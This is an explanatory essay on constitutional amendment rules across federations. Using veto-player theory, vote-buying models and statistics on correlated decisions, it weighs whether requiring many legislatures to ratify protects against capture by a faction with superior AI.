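# Requiring many legislatures and institutions to ratify constitutional change: does it protect against capture by a faction with an AI advantage?

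## How constitutional changes are put to several bodies for approval

Most countries make their constitution harder to change than an ordinary law. Some only require a larger majority in parliament. Many others, especially federations, also require the agreement of other bodies, such as a second chamber, the voters, or the legislatures of the country's regions. A federation is a country whose regions have their own governments. These regions are its federal units, such as states in the United States and Nigeria, provinces in Canada, cantons in Switzerland, and Länder in Germany.

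An amendment usually passes through two stages. Someone with the power to do so proposes a text, and then other bodies vote on it. Ratification is their approval, which the amendment needs to become law. A consenting body is any legislature, chamber, electorate or institution whose approval a change needs, or whose approval counts towards a required number. Political scientists use the narrower term veto player for an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the existing rules. The US Senate is a veto player for any amendment that starts in Congress. Ohio's legislature is only a consenting body, because an amendment can become law without Ohio's approval if enough other states ratify it.

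One reason to require approval from many bodies is the fear of capture, in which a faction gains control of the constitution's rules for its own benefit. Unlike a coup, capture may happen through steps that are each formally lawful.

India came close to an example in 1976, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was ruling under a state of emergency and her majority in Parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment. Among many other changes, it added two clauses to the article on amendments. One barred every court from questioning a constitutional amendment, and the other declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. Because the clauses altered the amendment article itself, the legislatures of at least half the states had to ratify them. They did, so the requirement did not block the clauses. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Amendment of the Constitution*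 prints both, with a note that the Supreme Court declared them invalid in the Minerva Mills case of 1980.

### Article V, step by step

Article V of the US Constitution, written in 1787, is the best-known rule of this kind. The Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, required Congress and every state to approve an amendment. The Constitution Annotated's *Amending the Constitution* (2022) recounts how attempts to let Congress levy import duties failed under that rule. Charles Pinckney, a delegate from South Carolina, complained that measures had failed with eleven or twelve of the thirteen states in favour.

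The legal scholar Robert Natelson recounts the choice of a ratification threshold at the Philadelphia convention in the Heritage Foundation's *Amendments—Ratification Process*. Roger Sherman still wanted every state to agree to amendments. James Wilson proposed two-thirds of the states and lost by six votes to five, then proposed three-fourths and won unanimously. This all happened on or about a single day in September, and the fraction looks more like the result of bargaining than of a calculation about how many states must consent to keep a constitution safe. James Madison defended the result as a middle course between a constitution that was too easy to change and one that kept its faults forever. Alexander Hamilton was more skeptical of large required majorities in general. He wrote that under such a rule people "are apt to rest satisfied that all is safe" and forget how much good the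 rule can prevent.

Two-thirds of the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Senate can propose an amendment. In 1920 the Supreme Court interpreted this as two-thirds of the members present, provided there is a quorum. Every amendment so far has started this way. Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 proposals, Congress has sent 33 of them to the states, and the states have ratified 27. Nearly all the proposals that failed therefore failed in Congress. The states' consent still matters, because Congress has little reason to send out an amendment that it expects them to refuse.

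A convention can also propose amendments. Congress must call one if the legislatures of two-thirds of the states (34 of 50) apply for it. George Mason wanted this route because Congress might otherwise block changes that the states favoured. No such convention has ever met. Any amendments it proposed would still need to be ratified like any others.

Congress then chooses whether to send the amendment to the state legislatures or to ratifying conventions, which each state elects to vote in its legislature's place. According to Natelson, Congress can make this choice by a simple majority. Congress has picked conventions only once, in 1933, for the repeal of Prohibition.

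Whichever mode is used, three-fourths of the states must approve, which today means 38 of 50. When legislatures ratify, each chamber votes yes or no. NCSL's *Amending the U.S. Constitution*, a guide from the state legislatures' own association, warns that a state invalidates its ratification if it alters the wording. The governor need not sign. Natelson adds that the Supreme Court has twice held that a ratifying legislature is not bound by constraints in its state's constitution, such as a governor's veto or a compulsory referendum, and that a majority of those present and voting is enough unless the chamber's rules require more. A state legislature can therefore face fewer checks when ratifying a federal amendment than when passing an ordinary state law.

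The president has no part in the amendment process. When the Supreme Court upheld the Eleventh Amendment in 1798, Justice Samuel Chase remarked during the argument that the president "has nothing to do with" proposing or adopting amendments. Abraham Lincoln signed the resolution for the Thirteenth Amendment anyway, but his signature had no legal effect. According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, the resolution now goes to the Archivist of the United States rather than the White House. The Archivist notifies the governors, collects the states' ratification documents and certifies the result. The Archivist's office checks that the documents are in order but does not judge whether a state's ratification was valid. The amendment takes effect on the day the last necessary state ratifies, even if the certificate is issued later.

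Congress may also set a deadline for ratification. The states sometimes act quickly. They ratified the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to eighteen, 100 days after Congress proposed it, according to the dates in *United States Constitutional Amendment Process* (Gehring, 2016), a guide for Minnesota's legislators.

### Why 38 states mean 75 or 76 chambers

Forty-nine state legislatures have two chambers, a lower house and a senate, and both must approve an amendment. Nebraska's voters chose a single chamber in 1934, and the Nebraska Legislature's *On Unicameralism* confirms that no other state has followed. Ratification by 38 states therefore requires the votes of 75 chambers if Nebraska is one of them, and 76 if it is not.

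MultiState's *State Legislatures*, a guide from a lobbying firm, counts 99 of these chambers, from the Alaska Senate with 20 members to the New Hampshire House with 400, and about 7,386 seats in all. The average chamber has about 75 seats, so a bare majority is 38 people. Across 76 chambers, an amendment therefore needs the votes of about 2,900 state legislators if everyone attends, in addition to 290 representatives and 67 senators in Congress. A campaign that concentrated on states with small chambers could need fewer votes.

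Blocking an amendment requires fewer bodies than ratifying one. An amendment fails if 13 states don't ratify it, and in a state with two chambers, either one can prevent ratification. An opponent who controls one chamber in each of 13 states, out of 99 chambers nationwide, can therefore block an amendment. If Congress chooses ratifying conventions instead, approval requires one convention in each of 38 states, with delegates whom voters elect solely for that purpose.

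### Other designs

Few constitutions demand the agreement of so many separate chambers. The table gives the ordinary rule in eight federations.

| Country | To propose or pass the text | Further consent | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds of members present in each house, or a convention at the request of 34 state legislatures | Legislatures or ratifying conventions in three-fourths of the states | 38 of 50 states |
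| Germany | Two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag | Two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat | 46 of 69 votes |
| Switzerland | Majority in both chambers, or a petition by 100,000 voters | A majority of voters and a majority of cantons | 12 of 23 cantonal votes |
| Australia | Majority of all members in both houses, or twice in one house | A majority of voters nationally and in most states | 4 of 6 states |
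| India | Two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, in each house | For listed subjects only, half the state legislatures | 14 of 28 states |
| Mexico | Two-thirds of members present in Congress | A majority of the legislatures of the states and Mexico City | 17 of 32 legislatures |
| Nigeria | Two-thirds of all members in each house | The assemblies of two-thirds of the states | 24 of 36 states |
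| Canada | Majority in both houses | Legislatures of two-thirds of the provinces, with at least half the population | 7 of 10 provinces |

Germany requires approval from the fewest bodies. Under Article 79 of its constitution, the Basic Law (in English on Legislationline), only the two federal chambers must approve an amendment. The upper chamber, the Bundesrat, consists of members of the 16 Land governments. Each Land has three to six seats depending on its population, for a total of 69 according to the Venice Commission's *Report on Bicameralism*, and an amendment needs 46 votes according to the Bundesrat's *Consent bills*. Regional parliaments and citizens do not vote. But Article 79 protects some things from amendment by any majority, including the division of the country into Länder and the basic principles of Articles 1 and 20, such as human dignity and democracy.

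Switzerland and Australia put every amendment to the voters and count the same ballots twice, once nationally and once by canton or state. Six small or divided Swiss cantons have half a vote each, so the 26 cantons have 23 votes in total. Switzerland has no minimum turnout, according to ch.ch's *Popular majority and majority of the cantons*, a government information page. In both countries, a proposal can reach the voters even if a parliamentary body opposes it. The constitution of the Swiss Confederation allows 100,000 voters to put a specific text to the people and the cantons. Parliament can recommend rejection and offer a counter-proposal, but it cannot keep a valid initiative off the ballot. In Australia, according to the section reproduced in the Parliamentary Education Office's *Mode of altering the Constitution*, one house can pass a proposal twice, three months apart, and the Governor-General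 may then submit it to the voters without the other house's approval. Counting the bodies named in a constitution can therefore overstate how many a campaign has to win over.

India, Mexico and Nigeria are closer to the American pattern. India requires the states' approval only for amendments on listed subjects, which include the election of the president, the states' seats in Parliament and the amendment article itself. Fundamental rights are not on the list, so Parliament can amend them alone, subject to the Supreme Court's 1973 doctrine that no amendment may alter the constitution's basic structure. India limited the states' role deliberately. When its Constituent Assembly debated the article in 1949, according to the commentary in *Power of Parliament to amend the Constitution and procedure therefor*, the chairman of the Drafting Committee defended that role as a protection for the states'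 own interests. Most of the members who spoke thought the whole procedure too rigid and preferred a simple majority in Parliament.

Mexico's amendment rule has barely changed since 1917. The original text, given in the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Constitución Política de los Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2020), required two-thirds of the members present in Congress and a majority of the state legislatures. The current text, in UNAM's *Artículo 135* (2021), adds the legislature of Mexico City. Nigeria's constitution, in the text on Jurist.ng, requires two-thirds of all members, whether or not they are present, so low attendance makes an amendment harder to pass in Nigeria but easier in Mexico. Nigeria does not put amendments to a referendum. Some groups have called for one, but PLAC's *Step by Step Guide to the Process of Amending the Nigerian Constitution* (2021) reports that the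 National Assembly has always refused, on the ground that the constitution does not provide for it.

Canada's figures come from its Constitution Act, 1982, which also requires all ten provinces to consent to changes on a few subjects, such as the monarchy.

### A faction with much better AI

All these rules date from a time when persuading many assemblies took many people. A campaign for an American amendment ordinarily needs staff and lobbyists in at least 38 state capitals. They have to learn each chamber's rules and calendar, find out what several thousand legislators want and fear, draft testimony, answer objections and rally voters in the right districts. Most of this is skilled labour, which the campaign has to pay for again in every state.

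An AI-advantaged faction is one with AI systems much stronger than anything its opponents can use. It might be a governing party, a company, a foreign government or some other group. If such a faction wanted an amendment letting the president dismiss judges at will, its systems could read the public record of every state legislator and write a separate case for each one. They could follow all 99 chambers at once, prepare local advertisements and letters, and redraft an argument within minutes of the first objection. Once the faction had built such a system for one state, extending it to the next might cost very little. Its opponents would have to do the same work more slowly, or by hand.

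Even if a faction had an AI advantage, elected people would still cast the votes, and chambers would still keep their own calendars (Nebraska's 49 senators sit for 60 days in even-numbered years and 90 in odd ones). A well-written letter also may not win a legislator's vote. The question is whether requiring more bodies to consent makes a constitution harder for such a faction to capture, or whether AI lets one actor influence all of them at once.

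There are three views on whether requiring more bodies to consent protects against capture. The first is that each additional body makes capture harder, because the faction must win over another set of people with their own voters, interests and rules. The second is that having more bodies gives little protection if they share a party, a network or a technology, because a faction can then capture them all together. The third is that requiring more bodies to consent mainly helps small minorities block change, and pushes everyone else to go around the formal process.

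The added-cost view and the single-target view differ on a factual question, which is how independently 38 legislatures make their decisions. The blocking view doesn't depend on the answer, because on this view a faction that can't get an amendment ratified will try to get its way through courts, decrees or ordinary laws.

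## The view that each added body makes capture harder

This view is the oldest of the three. James Madison gave its classic statement in *The Federalist*, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. In Federalist 10, he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He thought nobody could remove the causes of faction, so a constitution had to control its effects. His remedy was a large republic, which contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to have a common motive for oppressing anyone. Even if a majority has such a motive, its members will find it harder to discover how many they are and to act together. In Federalist 51, Madison added the division of power. The people give some power to the states and some to the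 federal government, and each level splits its share among separate branches, an arrangement he called a "double security".

Neither essay is about amendments, but the reasoning also applies to them. A faction that wants an amendment must win the same decision in many places with different interests. Part of Madison's argument depends on communication being difficult, and that part has grown weaker since the telegraph. A faction with an AI advantage would have little trouble finding its sympathizers in fifty states. The part about interests holds up better, because legislators in Wyoming and Rhode Island answer to different voters regardless of what AI the faction has.

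Federalist 62, on the Senate, comes closest to this question. Madison wrote there that a second chamber makes the people twice as safe, because any scheme of "usurpation or perfidy" then needs two separate bodies to agree. He added that the protection grows with how unlike the two bodies are, a condition his admirers often leave out. He also conceded that the check might sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial", in a passage that Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* quotes.

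The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this trade-off into a calculation in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would choose without knowing which side of later votes they would be on. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, set out the costs this person weighs. External costs are the harm a person suffers from other people's decisions, here from amendments they oppose. Decision costs are the effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains lost when somebody holds out for more. As a rule requires more people to agree, external costs fall, reaching zero at unanimity, when everyone has a veto. Decision costs rise, and they rise steeply near unanimity because each person knows that the others can't proceed without them. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of external and decision costs.

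When a decision could do lasting harm, external costs weigh more and the best rule is closer to unanimity. Capture is about as large an external cost as politics can produce, so by this reasoning a serious threat of capture by a faction with better AI is a reason to require more consents. The case is stronger if AI also lowers decision costs by making honest bargaining quicker. But requiring another consent helps only if it makes a harmful amendment less likely. If a faction that wins ten legislatures would also win the eleventh, requiring the eleventh raises decision costs without reducing external costs.

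Buchanan and Tullock recognized that a second chamber makes capture harder, according to *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012). The more the two chambers differ in whom they represent, the harder it is for one coalition to hold both. Vote trading between members of the two chambers makes it easier.

### The outcomes that nobody can change

The political scientist Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, gives the view a more exact form. He defines the core of a constitution as the set of outcomes that cannot be changed, given the amendment rules and what the players want. (Lawyers often use the same word for clauses that no majority may amend, like those that Article 79 protects in Germany. Tsebelis means something else.)

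An example shows how the core works. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 is a constitution under which nobody can dismiss a judge, and 10 is one under which the president can dismiss any judge at will. The present rule is at 2. An amendment must pass both a lower house whose majority wants 6 and a senate whose majority wants 8. Each majority accepts a proposal only if it is closer than the present rule to the point that majority wants.

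The core runs from 6 to 8, because any move between those points pleases one chamber and displeases the other. The present rule lies outside the core, so the two chambers can agree to change it. Both prefer anything between 2 and 10 to the present rule, so a faction that controls the wording can propose 9.9 and get it passed. The table shows the result if an assembly of the states must also agree.

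| What the assembly wants | Core | What can replace the present rule |
|---|---|---|
| (no assembly) | 6 to 8 | Anything between 2 and 10 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | Anything between 2 and 10 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | Anything between 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Nothing |

An assembly that wants 1 blocks the faction completely. One that wants 3 allows only a small change. One that wants 7 makes no difference, because 7 lies between the two chambers' positions.

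Adding a veto player never shrinks the core, because any amendment that three players accept is also acceptable to the first two. The new player may rule out some amendments or add no protection at all, but it can't make an amendment easier to pass. This is the most solid part of the view that each added body makes capture harder.

The proof applies only to veto players, and an American state isn't one. If the United States grew from 51 states to 52, three-fourths would still round up to 39, so a campaign would need the same number of ratifications and could seek them from one more state. Adding a body can therefore make ratification slightly easier when the rule requires only a fraction of the bodies to consent.

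Tsebelis also takes the players' preferences as given. A faction with much better AI would try to change them, perhaps by persuading an assembly that wants 1 to want 7, or try to buy the votes it lacked. The theory of the core doesn't account for how difficult or expensive this would be, and the view that each added body makes capture harder depends on that.

### What it costs to win every chamber

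Economists have worked out the price of capture in models of vote buying. "Buying" can mean bribes, campaign money, favours or any other effort that moves a vote. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) introduced a model in which one side pays for yes votes, and then its opponents get a last chance to pay for no votes.

Suppose a chamber of 75 members decides by simple majority, its members don't care about the bill itself, and the opponents have $1 million. If the faction pays only the 38 members it needs, the opponents can spend the whole million on luring away one of them, so the faction must offer each of the 38 $1 million. If it pays all 75, the opponents must win over 38 members to stop the bill. The faction can prevent this by offering each member about $26,300, so that any 38 offers add up to $1 million. Paying all 75 members therefore costs just under $2 million,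 compared with $38 million for paying only the 38 it needs.

The faction thus needs about twice its opponents' budget. This ratio is called the chamber's hurdle factor. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008) take the term from the economists Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*. Where all members count equally, the hurdle factor is the number of members divided by the size of the smallest group that can block a proposal. It is about 2 under majority rule and about 3 under a two-thirds rule.

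When a bill must pass several chambers, the faction's costs add up. The opponents need to stop the bill in only one chamber and can spend their whole $1 million there, so the faction must secure every chamber against the full amount. Two chambers under majority rule would cost it about $4 million.

The same arithmetic gives a rough price for Article V. The two-thirds votes in Congress cost about 3 million in each chamber. To block ratification, the opponents must win a chamber in each of 13 states, so they have to split their million 13 ways. The faction's cheapest plan is to pay members in all 99 state chambers enough to make each chamber safe against a thirteenth of the opponents' money, which costs 99 × 2 ÷ 13, or about 15 million. The total is therefore about 21 million, compared with 2 million in a country where a single chamber can amend the constitution by majority vote. If the faction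 needed all fifty states to ratify, instead of being able to lose 12, the states alone would cost about 198 million.

These figures measure relative strength, so a large advantage in AI works like a larger budget. A faction with the same money as its opponents would meet the requirement if its AI systems made each dollar it spent on influence 21 times as effective. The calculation also assumes that the faction pays separately in every chamber, which proponents of the single-target view reject.

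Chambers can also make themselves more expensive to influence. In *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, Myerson and Diermeier (1999) model chambers that choose their own internal rules. They found that a chamber that shares power with another chamber, or with a president who holds a veto, has a reason to create internal veto players or supermajority rules, because a chamber that is harder to win over attracts larger payments. The members of a single-chamber legislature may prefer to delegate power to a leader. State legislatures have some of this freedom when they ratify, because a simple majority is enough unless the chamber's own rules require more.

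All of this assumes that the opponents are organized, have money and move last. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study a buyer who has no rival but faces members who dislike the proposal. In their first example, a committee of three needs two votes. Each member's dislike is an amount between 0 and 1 that only the member knows. To be certain of winning, a buyer who pays only two members must offer each of them 1, for a total of 2. If the buyer pays all three, a little over 8/27 each is enough, or about 0.89 in total. When all three are paid, each is less likely to cast the deciding vote, so each will accept less.

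For the same reason, the price rises less than proportionally when the committee and the number of required votes both grow. Only a unanimity rule removes the problem, because then every vote matters. Ratification by 38 of 50 states could have the same weakness, because legislators who expect forty other states to ratify give up little by voting to ratify.

### When a second chamber makes lobbying cheaper

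*Reforming Legislatures* (Facchini and Testa 2009) disputes the claim that a lobby always has to pay more when there are more chambers. In its model, a single lobby bargains with legislators who want to pass a public project before their time runs out. The lobby profits from an expensive version of the project, and the voters want a cheap one. If there is only one chamber, its majority can reject the lobby's offer and then pass the cheap version by itself, so the lobby has to pay well to win its support. If two chambers must act in turn, a rejection uses up time and the project may die before the other chamber reaches it. Legislators therefore have less to gain from rejecting the offer, so they accept a smaller payment.

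Facchini and Testa mainly have state budgets in mind, since legislators fill them with favours as the deadline approaches. Their result depends on that deadline. In a later version, *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (2016), they again found that a second chamber can make legislators more accountable when time isn't short, especially if both chambers have equal powers. They also note that Nebraska, which people feared would become a "lobbyist's paradise" when it gave up its second chamber, now ranks among the least corrupt states. One state is weak evidence, but it does count against the simplest form of the view that each added body makes capture harder.

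Their argument applies less well to ratification than to budgets. It depends on legislators losing something if no bill passes. A legislature that ignores a proposed amendment keeps the constitution it has, and it can't redraft the text. The argument becomes more relevant if the faction attaches the amendment to something legislators badly want by a certain date.

Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, studied how often the second chamber in American state legislatures goes along with bills from the first, and found the most scrutiny in professionalized legislatures, where members have time and resources to examine the other chamber's work. Many state legislatures are part-time and have few staff. A faction with strong AI would gladly supply them with research, which they would have little means of checking.

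### Coin tosses and state constitutions

Dixon and Holden offer a statistical reason why size protects against capture. Suppose that each member of a body votes by tossing a coin, and that an amendment needs two-thirds. It passes 50% of the time with 3 members, 34% with 6, 19% with 12, 8% with 24, and less than 1% with 100. A lopsided vote is less likely to happen by chance in a larger body because the result stays closer to the underlying average, which here is an even split.

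This illustration is about the size of one body, but the same calculation applies to the number of bodies. If each of thirteen states decided by coin toss and ten had to ratify, an amendment would succeed about 4.6% of the time. With fifty states and 38 needed, it would succeed about once in 6,500 tries.

A faction with a real advantage, however, can raise each state's chance of voting yes above one-half. Suppose it raises that chance to 80% in every state, and the states still decide independently. It then succeeds about 75% of the time with thirteen states and about 81% with fifty. Once the chance in each state exceeds the three-fourths share of states required for ratification, having many states helps the faction. A large number of states protects against accidental majorities, but not against a campaign that is persuasive nearly everywhere.

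Dixon and Holden treated the growth of Congress and of the union as a problem in an earlier paper, *Amending the Constitution: Article V and the Effect of Voting Rule Inflation* (2009). They balanced the risk that a majority oppresses a minority against the risk that a small minority blocks a useful change. They calculated that if Article V's original thresholds were right in 1789, the right ones for 2008 would be 53% of the House, 59% of the Senate and 62% of the states, or 31 states rather than 38. Someone who fears capture might welcome the extra difficulty of the current thresholds. The calculation depends heavily on assuming that the 1789 thresholds were right, and the framers settled on them by bargaining.

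Dixon and Holden (2011) tested the effect of legislature size on constitutional amendment in 41 US states, whose constitutions are much easier to amend than the federal one. They first compared each state's total number of amendments with the size of its lower house. A house larger by one standard deviation (a typical gap between states) was associated with 0.143 fewer amendments a year, compared with an average of 1.37. But the p-value was 0.166, so chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about one time in six.

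Dixon and Holden then used the data year by year, with 4,372 observations. The estimated effect grew to 0.27 fewer amendments a year and was significant at the 1% level. The larger sample adds less evidence than its size suggests, because the size of a state's lower house hardly ever changes, so most of the extra observations repeat the same comparison between the same 41 states. Dixon and Holden partly addressed this problem with simpler tests that allow for repeated observations of one state, and the effect of size was again significant at the 1% level.

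Another of Dixon and Holden's results fits this view less well. Some states require the legislature to pass an amendment in two successive sessions, which amounts to an extra consent, but the requirement had no significant effect in their study on how often those states amend their constitutions.

### Whether amendment rules matter at all

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2014) compared 790 past and present constitutions across countries and concluded that stricter amendment rules don't make amendments rarer. They reported that the institutional variables were "never statistically significant" and often had the wrong sign. A better predictor was what they call amendment culture, a society's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

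Tsebelis objects to that measure. He argues that the old constitution's record is irrelevant if its amendment rules were different. If the record is relevant, Ginsburg and Melton are using a country's past amendment rate to predict its present one, which nearly always works and makes every other variable look weaker than it is. He also objects to the sample, since many of the 790 constitutions belonged to dictatorships that ignored them.

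Tsebelis's own index covers 94 democracies and adds up the share of votes that an amendment needs in each elected body. Greece requires two successive parliaments to agree, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. A second chamber counts only to the extent that its party make-up differs from that of the first. In Germany both chambers must approve by two-thirds, and the difference between them is 0.281, so the second chamber raises the score by 28% instead of doubling it. Although Tsebelis defends amendment rules, his index counts two chambers with identical party shares as one.

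Countries with higher rigidity scores amended their constitutions less often. A one-standard-deviation increase in rigidity went with a third of a standard deviation fewer amendments (standardized coefficient −0.335, p = 0.0003). The effect is clear but not large, accounting for about 11% of the variation between countries.

Tsebelis argues that the theory predicts how much amendment rates vary among countries as well as their average. A flexible constitution is necessary for frequent major amendments but not sufficient for them. Strict rules make amendments rare, but under loose rules politicians may amend constantly or may leave the text alone because they are content with it. Amendment rates should therefore vary widely among countries with flexible constitutions and be low in all countries with rigid ones. An ordinary regression fits a line through the averages and treats the spread around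 it as noise, whereas Tsebelis tests whether the spread narrows as rigidity rises.

He repeated the test on 103 democracies in a chapter of his 2025 book *Changing the Rules*. In Tsebelis (2025), *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, the average number of amendments falls with rigidity, as before. For all amendments together, the narrowing of the spread isn't statistically significant (p = 0.105). For the more important amendments it is strong (p = 0.0005). When he restricts the sample to countries with higher democracy scores, the overall result for all amendments misses the usual 5% level at two of five cut-offs, while the result for important amendments holds at every one. (The chapter at one point calls high rigidity "necessary but not sufficient" for few amendments, which reverses the argument. High rigidity is sufficient for few amendments and not necessary.)

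Other scholars also link amendment rates to culture. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoided the weakness in Ginsburg and Melton's measure by using separate indices of national culture for 54 countries, and they found that more individualistic societies amend more often. Jackson (2015), in *The (Myth of Un)amendability of the US Constitution*, suggests that Americans amend so rarely partly because many of them oppose amendment as such. The role of rigidity is hard to settle partly because scholars don't agree on how to measure it, and Tsebelis's index has a correlation of only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's. Counting the bodies that must consent can also easily mislead, because constitution-makers tend to require larger majorities when fewer bodies are involved. Of the countries that require the consent of just one body, 89% demand at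 least two-thirds of its votes, compared with 52% of those that require three bodies.

For democracies, Tsebelis's argument is more convincing than Ginsburg and Melton's, mainly because their measure of culture is so close to what it is supposed to explain. But his finding is about amendments in general, so an amendment that entrenches a ruling party counts the same as one that lowers the voting age. His results for important amendments are more relevant, since a faction that wants control of the constitution needs large changes. He asked country experts to rate each amendment, and the top class included any that a supreme court later held unconstitutional. By that test, India's Forty-second Amendment belongs in the top class, and both houses of Parliament and at least half the state legislatures approved it.

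## The view that many bodies can be captured as one

Veto-player theory provides the strongest support for the added-cost view, but also the best argument against it. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this argument the absorption rule. A veto player whose preferences lie within the range of the others' preferences adds no constraint, so the others "absorb" it. An example is the assembly that wanted 7 when the two chambers wanted 6 and 8. Requiring the consent of a hundred more assemblies like it would not block any amendment that passed before.

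The proof works for any number of issues. Suppose all the existing players prefer some proposal to the present rule. If both are points on a map, a line separates the places nearer the proposal from those nearer the present rule. All the existing players are on the proposal's side. Anyone who stands among them is on that side too, and therefore also prefers the proposal.

Absorption is most complete when one party runs several institutions. Tsebelis writes that if American parties were uniform and disciplined, a party that held the presidency, the House and the Senate would turn three veto players into one, and a party that held two of the three would leave two. He doesn't think real American parties behave this way, and he describes the three players in 1993 and 1994, when the Democrats held all of them, as close together but not identical. By the same reasoning, 38 legislatures under one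 disciplined party would protect a constitution about as well as a single legislature.

In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis applies the idea to constitutional amendments. He writes that before 1994, Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, had a large enough majority to change the constitution at will. Voters can also be absorbed if their position lies between those of the two chambers. A referendum then adds no obstacle, because voters would approve any amendment both chambers had passed.

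A body that adds no protection now may add some after the next election. In France, the president's consent makes no difference while the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as laws in Parliament. A faction therefore has to hold all the bodies at once, which is harder if their elections fall on different dates. Requiring large majorities also makes it harder for one party to control every step. A party with 51% of each house of Congress can't propose an amendment by itself, although narrow control of both chambers is enough to ratify one in most state legislatures.

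When a rule requires only a fraction of the bodies to ratify, most of them may not constrain the faction. If the fifty states are ranked from most reluctant to most willing, a campaign can ignore the twelve most reluctant, because only 38 need to ratify. It must satisfy the thirteenth, and if it does, the 37 more willing states will ratify too. The protection then depends on how much that thirteenth state differs from Congress, and adding more states like the willing ones doesn't help.

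### When a shared cause moves every state

The coin-toss argument for large numbers holds only if the deciders are at least partly independent, as Dixon and Holden acknowledge. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that every state ratifies because of a shared cause, such as a panic after an attack, a landslide for one party, or a persuasion campaign that works everywhere. The other 95% of the time, the states toss coins as before.

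The shared cause raises the probability of ratification from 4.6% to 9.4% with thirteen states (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0461), and from about 0.015% to 5.01% with fifty. Going from thirteen states to fifty makes success by coin toss about 300 times less likely, but the chance of success through the shared cause stays at 5%, as it would even with a thousand states. With fifty states, the shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the cases in which the amendment succeeds.

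Capture is also a danger when states decide independently, as the earlier example of a faction with an 80% chance in every state showed. The table keeps the assumption of independence and extends that example to other chances and to a unanimity rule.

| Chance of yes in each state | 10 of 13 | 38 of 50 | All 13 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6% | 0.015% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 70% | 42% | 22% | 1.0% | almost 0 |
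| 80% | 75% | 81% | 5.5% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 99.7% | almost 100% | 51% | 7.7% |

If a faction has a 70% chance of winning each state, fifty states protect better than thirteen when about three-fourths must ratify. If all must agree, every added independent state lowers the faction's chance of success, however persuasive it is. A faction with a 95% chance in each state wins all of thirteen about half the time and all of fifty about one time in thirteen. But requiring unanimity gives no protection against a cause that sways every state together.

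### How many independent bodies there really are

Statisticians have a rough measure for this problem. If n bodies decide, and r is the average correlation between two bodies' decisions (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree), their decisions carry about as much information as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent bodies. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this formula in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* by asking how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker as uncertain as a given group of experts who tend to make the same errors. Broomell and Budescu reproduce it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*.

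If the correlation between legislatures (r) is 0.2, fifty legislatures count as about 4.6 independent ones. Thirteen would count as 3.8, so the other 37 add less than one. However many legislatures there are, they can't count as more than 1/r independent ones, which is 5 here.

Correlations among people can be much higher than 0.2. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, each using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula the thirteen count as about 1.6 independent forecasters. Nobody was trying to influence them, but they worked for the same company and looked at the same numbers.

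Legislatures that rely on AI to examine an amendment could become more alike in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Together they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families.

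Buying AI from different companies may not help legislatures much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on judging which of two responses is better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent models. Adding weaker, openly available models to a set of six leading ones raised the set's effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. Votes on a constitution often have no right answer, unlike these tests, but the results show how a claim that fools one legislature's AI could fool most of the others, even if no party connects the legislatures.

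When applied to ratification, the formula assumes that all pairs of bodies are about equally correlated, or uses an average when they aren't. It also describes how much an average varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how a majority vote will turn out. Two imaginary federations, each with fifty states, illustrate the difference. In both, each state votes yes half the time and the correlation between states is 0.2, so the formula counts each federation as 4.6 bodies.

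In one hypothetical federation, all the states ratify together 10% of the time and all refuse together 10% of the time. The other 80% of the time, each state independently has a 50% chance of ratifying. An amendment that needs 38 states passes about 10% of the time. In a second federation, half of all years are good for the faction and half are bad. Each state independently has a 72.4% chance of ratifying in a good year and a 27.6% chance in a bad one. The same amendment passes about 17% of the time.

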